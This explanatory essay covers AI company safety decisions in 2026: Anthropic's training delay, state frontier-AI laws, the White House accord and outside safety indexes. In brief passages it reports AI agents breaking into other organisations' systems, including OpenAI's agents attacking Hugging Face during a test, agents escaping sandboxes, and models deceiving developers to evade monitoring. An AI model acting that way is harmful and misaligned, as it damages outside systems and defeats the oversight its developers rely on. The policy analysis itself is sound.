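| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its classifiers improve | Limited internal use of a frontier model |

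Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic intends the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

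Researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given them. The rule also exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. Better monitoring, for instance, may make a model safer and also let Anthropic train it for longer, so the distinction between safety work and other work will often be unclear.

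Anthropic is using the time before January to strengthen its security and alignment work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic also reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei says other companies are finding flaws on a similar scale.

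Moving staff is probably a more reliable sign of commitment than the January date. Engineers who leave pretraining for security take time to replace, and if the moves had not happened, their colleagues would soon notice and might tell people at other companies.

### How much six weeks cost

The cost of a six-week delay depends on how close Anthropic's rivals are. Suppose one is 13 weeks behind. If the delay carries through to the finished model, the lead shrinks to

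13 − 6 = 7 weeks

and a rival that was five weeks behind would move ahead. Six weeks also matter more as development speeds up. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in a year, six weeks in late 2026 were worth about twelve in late 2025.

The delay may set Anthropic back by less than the full six weeks. Until January, it can use the chips intended for pretraining to serve customers or do other research. Some of the security work might otherwise have interrupted the training run later, and better data could produce a better model.

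Outsiders cannot measure the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. In it, according to Tech Trenches, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights better. Because of the prospectus, even this critic believes that Anthropic rescheduled something.

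### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a record $81 billion listing. Amodei published his essay eleven days later. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion at around that time, so the rise added roughly $200 billion to its value.

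Some people had expected a pause to have a very different effect. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagined Anthropic losing perhaps $2 billion in value a day because safety researchers had found its models unsafe. Anthropic's actual delay was much easier for investors to accept, since the company reported no incident and kept selling its existing models. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updated Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing.

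Investors evidently did not treat the announcement as a serious loss, but the rise in the share price does not prove that they reward caution. The prospectus had already disclosed the delay. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

The timing looks convenient for a company that wants a reputation for care. But Anthropic chose the delay before the listing, when a slower schedule could have put investors off, and this counts slightly in its favour. Investors had already seen the decision described as a risk, and the essay gave a wider audience a favourable account of it. Publishing the essay therefore required little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of care, regardless of what the company gave up by delaying.

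### Rules that would slow everyone

In the essay, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace development across the whole frontier. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless their safeguards also improve. According to Tech Trenches, he also wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

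Critics of such proposals suspect that the leading companies want rules that would hurt their rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a small one, and if every lab has to wait equally long, the leader may keep its lead. But a long wait would especially burden Anthropic, which relies heavily on AI in its own research. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, positions that a company mainly seeking protection from competitors would have little reason to take.

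Tech Trenches has a stronger complaint, which is that the delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and only Anthropic decides what is satisfactory. In June, the blog had criticised an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down because it applied only if every rival did the same. The November delay has no such condition, which is a real improvement. Mowshowitz raises a similar problem in his reply to the essay (thezvi). Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how he would find that out. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every country.

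### Rivals that keep going

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon 12 days after disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations, and began selling it widely in mid-October. Meta also seemed to be pressing ahead in August, judging by PYMNTS's headline, though it delayed a Muse launch over safety and security concerns. Google and Meta, two of the four companies whose models were involved in break-ins, kept competing while OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training. That may be why OpenAI and Anthropic ask for common rules so often.

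On the same day that Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI increasingly makes such decisions without knowing what standards other labs follow. This lack of information is the problem of hidden capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

One proposal would limit how far AI should surpass human intelligence, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. A company would also have to show that its safeguards were good enough before its models passed each of a series of thresholds. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model.

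To define the thresholds, they suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress over time even though the figures could help competitors.

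Perplexity is a simple measure, but companies could compare their scores fairly only if they used the same text and the same method of calculation. It also reflects pretraining better than reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became much better at breaking into other companies' systems.

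## Laws and agreements that turned voluntary measures into duties

Some of the common rules that OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in November 2026 already existed. By then the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models. The leading companies were already doing much of what these laws require.

A measure that the law requires is weak evidence of what a company would do voluntarily, so it matters whether the measure came before the law applied. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections (May 2025) and OpenAI's safeguards on ChatGPT agent (July 2025) came before any of these duties applied. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, one day before the first European duties applied. The companies could anticipate the European law, which the EU had adopted in 2024, so it may have influenced even these measures. The restricted releases and training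 pauses of 2026 were still mostly voluntary, because none of these laws specifically required a company to hold back a model or stop training. System cards published in 2026 are weaker evidence, because California now requires much of their content.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Main duties | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Documentation; for the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
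| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Similar to New York's, plus an independent audit every year | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
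| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an oversight team, an outside evaluator and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They define a large developer as a developer of such models that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

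European and American penalties differ far more than the duties they enforce. A European fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could reach $1.5 billion. The American fines are too small to deter a company by themselves, though a lawsuit by a state attorney general would also bring bad publicity. Anthropic, for example, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

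### The European code of practice

The duties the EU places on AI companies are broad, so in July 2025 it published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet them. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to write a safety framework and share it with the EU's AI Office, which supervises their models.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code that summer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. Meta must still obey the law and find its own way to show that it does.

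Whether a company signed is therefore weak evidence of how careful it was. Signing mostly gave companies a clearer idea of what the regulator would accept.

### What California added to safety frameworks

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Another law firm, Steptoe, says early proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems.

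In the law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made it an "industry best practice" to publish frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

| | Before 2026 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | A voluntary promise that 12 companies had kept by December 2025 | Compulsory for large developers |
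| Content | Each company chose | Ten topics, including theft of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company |
| Following it | Mainly a matter of reputation | Compulsory, with a fine for failing to |
| Changing it | Each company set its own rules | Allowed, but the company must publish important changes and its reasons within 30 days |
| How much risk is acceptable | Each company decided | Each company still decides |

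The main duty SB 53 adds is that a company must follow its own safety framework, and one that doesn't now risks a lawsuit. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A company can comply by writing down modest promises and keeping them. Because it can be fined for breaking them, it has a reason to promise less and to avoid specific promises, which are easier to break. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The law may have had nothing to do with that change, since Anthropic gave other reasons for it and has a separate compliance framework for California.

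SB 53 reinforced the practice of publishing system cards by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators by the day they release a new frontier model. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. xAI's six-week delay in publishing Grok 4's card in 2025 would probably break the law today. Companies that already published their cards on time had little to change.

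### Incidents the public may not hear about

SB 53 requires a company to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The law counts four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

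The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The known break-ins of 2026 injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last category could cover them. It might apply to agents that escaped their sandbox, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception. The company is also the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. The reports that companies file are not public, though from January 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary once a year.

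OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably told the public more about their break-ins than California law required. Google did not disclose its May incidents until September, after a newspaper asked about them, but the delay may not have broken this law.

The whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents when they go to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect them for talking to outside safety researchers, which was reportedly the issue in OpenAI's recent dismissals.

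### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require annual outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The company must let the auditor see unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the company may pay the auditor if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

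Starting in 2028, an auditor will have to check every year whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework. None of the company's November pilots includes such a check.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough. The center quotes one company's line, "we may also solicit external expert input", as an example of a promise too vague to audit. A company that says it "may" hire outside testers could hire none and pass, while one that promised to hire two before every release could fail by hiring only one.

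Auditors will also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Two California measures from September 2026 grew out of bills that addressed this problem. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety.

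### How the companies lobbied

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company helped pass all three state laws. OpenAI publicly opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but later joined Anthropic in supporting the Illinois bill, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

Much of the rest of the industry opposed the Illinois bill through its trade groups. The NYU center lists NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta. They argued that the audits were premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed safety standards. Another group, TechNet, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". These objections are partly right, but the legislature left a year and a half to prepare, and auditors are unlikely to train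 for the work until someone requires it. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that, according to the NYU center, industry heavily influenced.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have given their support because they want to hold rivals to standards they already meet. In the two-company game described earlier, a lab gains 1 by cutting safety work, whatever its rival does, so a fine of more than 1 for cutting it would make being careful the better choice for each lab. A company that wanted to be careful but feared falling behind its rivals would have good reason to ask for such a fine.

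The laws are a poor way to burden small competitors, which critics suspect is the companies' aim. A start-up with $50 million in revenue is exempt from the framework and the audit even if it trains a frontier model. It would also be odd for trade groups that represent some of the largest companies to fight a law that protected those companies from competition. The laws could be somewhat harder on a mid-sized lab just above the revenue threshold. If complying cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

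The evidence therefore fits better with companies wanting to bind their rivals. But a company doesn't need to care much about safety to support a law that mostly requires what it already does.

Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, divided the two companies. It would protect a developer from liability if its model caused a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage, including through a biological weapon. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety rules or signing a suitable testing agreement with the federal government.

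Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed this bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI had already published a framework, signed the European code and agreed to government testing, so it would have gained legal protection for doing little new. Anthropic was in much the same position, but its head of state policy said that a good law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic's opposition to a bill that would have protected it too is better evidence of sincerity than its support for SB 53, although opposing the bill also let the company distinguish itself from its main rival.

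Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough. In the same essay he proposes compulsory testing by outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. His November proposals for legislation go further. Such laws would restrict what Anthropic could sell, so backing them is riskier for the company than backing a duty to publish documents, though it will face that risk only if Congress acts.

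### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that includes some of the same measures but does not make them law. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length.

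Some of the accord's commitments go further on paper than SB 53. The California law requires neither an outside check nor a board committee, and its definition of an incident seems to exclude most of the break-ins that the accord describes. But the accord has no deadline or penalty, and the quoted commitments do not require companies to publish what the evaluator finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. A company could hire a sympathetic evaluator for a week and claim to have complied.

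No court can enforce the accord, so signing it required almost nothing of the six companies. They also all signed on the same day, so their signatures don't help outsiders tell which companies are more careful. Each company's later actions are more informative because they are voluntary. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its embedded evaluators, which suggests that the accord had some influence, and the limits on those evaluators' access show how much discretion it leaves companies. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

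### Congress and the state laws

By early December 2026 Congress had not turned these steps into law, and much of the federal effort had gone into overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that a bill resembling California's was "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Trump took a small step toward oversight by signing an order that created a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

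The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, citing Politico, that her new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

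The industry argues for a single national rule because different state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small businesses. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made this argument at a debate on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is fair for AI laws in general but weaker for frontier models, because the three states use the same thresholds and impose largely the same duties. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the result "essentially a national framework" (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

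## How outside graders rate the companies

Individual cases can be chosen to show that AI companies are becoming either more or less careful. A fairer test is to ask the same questions about many companies and repeat them over time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, has done this since 2024, and researchers at Stanford University have scored companies' openness since 2023.

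### How the AI Safety Index works

For the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report weaknesses in its models. They used public documents and companies' answers to a 35-question survey, and stopped gathering evidence on 3 June 2026.

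The experts graded each company against a fixed standard, not against its rivals. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every domain. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

A company seems to get a letter only if its score reaches that letter's full value. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, under the 2.3 that a C+ requires. (One sentence in the institute's report still gives it a C+.) The scores are therefore a better guide to change than the letters.

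### The grades since 2024

The table starts with the Future of Life Institute's first index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The 2025 columns come from the institute's summer and winter editions, both titled *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
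| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Among the six companies graded in every edition, the gap in average score between the three leaders and the other three grew from 0.83 in December 2024 to 1.37 in July 2026. The average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose from 1.67 to 2.32, while the average for Meta, xAI and Z.ai rose from 0.84 to 0.95.

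About two-thirds of that growth came between the first two editions, when the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, so some of it may be due to the new questions. For the seven companies in both 2025 editions, the gap between the top three and the rest shrank slightly, from 1.35 to 1.25, even though Cumming (2025) announced "a clear and growing divide" on the institute's behalf in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* in December 2025. The gap then widened to 1.49 by July 2026, mostly because xAI and DeepSeek did much worse.

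The three leaders moved closer together. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI fell from 0.81 points in the first edition to 0.38 in July 2026. The companies competing hardest at the frontier improved their scores while several weaker competitors stayed where they were, which does not fit a simple race to the bottom. There is little sign of a race to the top either, because only Meta has clearly improved outside the leading group, and the leaders' average has barely changed since December 2025, even though their models have become far more capable.

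### Better tests and weaker promises

The graders credited the leading companies with real safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test versions of their models that lack the usual refusals, work with outside testers and pay for reports of weaknesses. Meta is catching up. In 2024 its programme for rewarding such reports covered only attacks on privacy, but by 2026 it also covered catastrophic risks.

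The same panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

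These findings are compatible. Testing a model and paying for bug reports have predictable costs and help a company make a better product. Keeping a promise to stop could make it lose its lead. A company under competitive pressure would likely keep the first two measures and give up the open-ended promise, which is roughly what the panel observed.

Despite the praise for testing, Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for risk assessment fell from B in December 2025 to C+ in July 2026. The institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its current flagship model and almost none had secured a truly independent review of its own tests. OpenAI alone disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model, and it said this testing was completed only "after some period of broad internal use". The gap the graders had identified proved serious about six weeks after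 the institute stopped collecting evidence, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

The practice of publishing whistleblowing policies did spread as one would expect in a race to the top. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full policy, and it did so only after journalists revealed that the policy restricted former staff from criticising the company. The institute urged the others to publish theirs. Anthropic had promised to do so by December, and had done it by the following summer. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details. But publishing a policy takes little effort, and reviewers found that several companies did not treat critics as their policies said they would. Meta, for example, was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging the company.

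### Safety frameworks judged as risk management

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risks, ranks companies' safety frameworks using a method that resembles how other dangerous industries manage risk. It divides the work into four parts:

- **Identification:** does the company search systematically for ways its models could cause harm?
- **Analysis and evaluation:** does it turn the amount of risk it will accept into measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses?
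- **Treatment:** does it have safeguards for each stage, evidence that they work, and continuous monitoring?
- **Governance:** is it clear who is responsible, and does anyone independent check their decisions?

The Future of Life Institute uses these criteria and some of SaferAI's evidence for its safety frameworks domain, but its own panel does the grading. The table shows the results for the five companies in the index that have published a framework. The December 2024 grades are less comparable with the others because the institute used different criteria that year.

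| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D+ | D+ | D |

Most of the frameworks fall short on measurable thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons, for example, depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone, which two careful people could judge differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has graded every edition, asks for something much stricter, proof that the risk of a company losing control of its AI is below one in a hundred million per year, as for nuclear reactors. No company can do this today, partly because nobody knows how to calculate the risk. A more modest improvement would be to state in advance which test results would trigger which safeguards.

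Reviewers also found that executives usually make the final decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and outsiders cannot tell which of Google DeepMind's internal bodies could block a release that executives want. xAI does not say who must act when a model crosses a threshold, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

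Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- even though the panel criticised it in the same edition for abandoning its promise to pause. Reviewers gave it credit for making its new framework detailed, naming a responsible officer and providing for some outside reviews. The criteria may also have helped. In 2024 the institute had a separate indicator for "conditional pauses", but none of the four headings it now uses is specifically about stopping. A company can therefore lose credit for withdrawing a promise but still raise its grade by describing its procedures better.

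This is a serious flaw in the grade for anyone asking whether competition weakens safety. A detailed framework is useful, but the promise to pause was the part that would have required the biggest sacrifice from Anthropic.

### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers of foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many uses. It measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are. Its questions cover how a developer built its model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The researchers hoped that public scores would encourage companies to share more.

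| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 40 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked 19 developers to report on 100 indicators, and 14 did. Scores rose by 6 to 7 points in each of the index's three areas. The researchers took this as a sign that pressure from the index and elsewhere was working.

But the companies that agreed to report were probably more open than those that refused. If the five others had also taken part and scored 37, the average from the year before, the overall average would have been

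(14 × 58 + 5 × 37) ÷ 19 = 52

That would still have been a clear improvement, but most of it disappeared the following year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported an average of 40 and concluded that progress had reversed. Part of the drop may have other causes, because the team had planned from the start to adjust its indicators between editions, and the average also changes when different companies take part.

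The 2025 results help explain how openness could decline while system cards grew to more than 200 pages. Companies tended to publish their safety test results, but they said less about their methods and whether a model had seen the test questions during training. They also gave outsiders too little information to repeat the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm the labs' reported results. That report comes from the same university as the 2025 results, so it may draw on some of the same work.

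The five companies in the 2025 index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. If they are right, public rankings can push the worst performers to improve but give companies little reason to compete for the top spot.

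### How far to trust the grades

The AI Safety Index depends on what companies choose to reveal. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It also cannot always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but doesn't disclose them. For example, the graders could not consider the May break-ins by Google's models because Google had not yet disclosed them.

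For the same reason, the index leaves out how much companies invest in protecting their model weights. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data and its two-person rule for access to the weights therefore raised its grade little, if at all, although they are probably among its more expensive measures.

A company's rank can also depend on whether it answers the survey. Taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers can fill gaps in other domains. Meta did not answer the survey for the December 2025 edition but did for July 2026, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered for the December edition but not for July, and fell from fourth to seventh. Each company's willingness to answer probably explains some of its change in rank, but not all of it, since Meta had also published a fuller framework and run more tests, while graders criticised xAI for the large-scale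 generation of sexual images of children with its Grok model.

The institute and several of its graders also want governments to regulate AI much more strictly. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Another of its projects is a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. The index grades companies partly on whether they have endorsed that statement. The grader David Krueger calls the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) web page. Another grader, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that lobbies for AI laws.

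Strict graders would probably lower every company's score, so their views give more reason to doubt Anthropic's C+ than to doubt that it deserves a higher grade than xAI. The comparison is also somewhat uncertain, because the index rewards companies whose leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risks and support regulation. This favours a company like Anthropic over one that does similar work but says less about it publicly.

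Changes in the panel are a smaller problem. Each panel has had six to eight members, and Russell, Krueger, Revanur and Tegan Maharaj have served on all four panels. The institute has kept its indicators largely stable since 2025, though in July 2026 it added one on military use and one on how companies respond to serious incidents.

The July 2026 grades cover Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April, but not the training pauses, the embedded evaluators or most of what outsiders learned about the break-ins. These could raise or lower the next grades. Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so a change of one full letter in a domain changes the total by about 0.17. A gain of that size would raise Anthropic to a B-, and a loss of that size would lower Google DeepMind to a C-.
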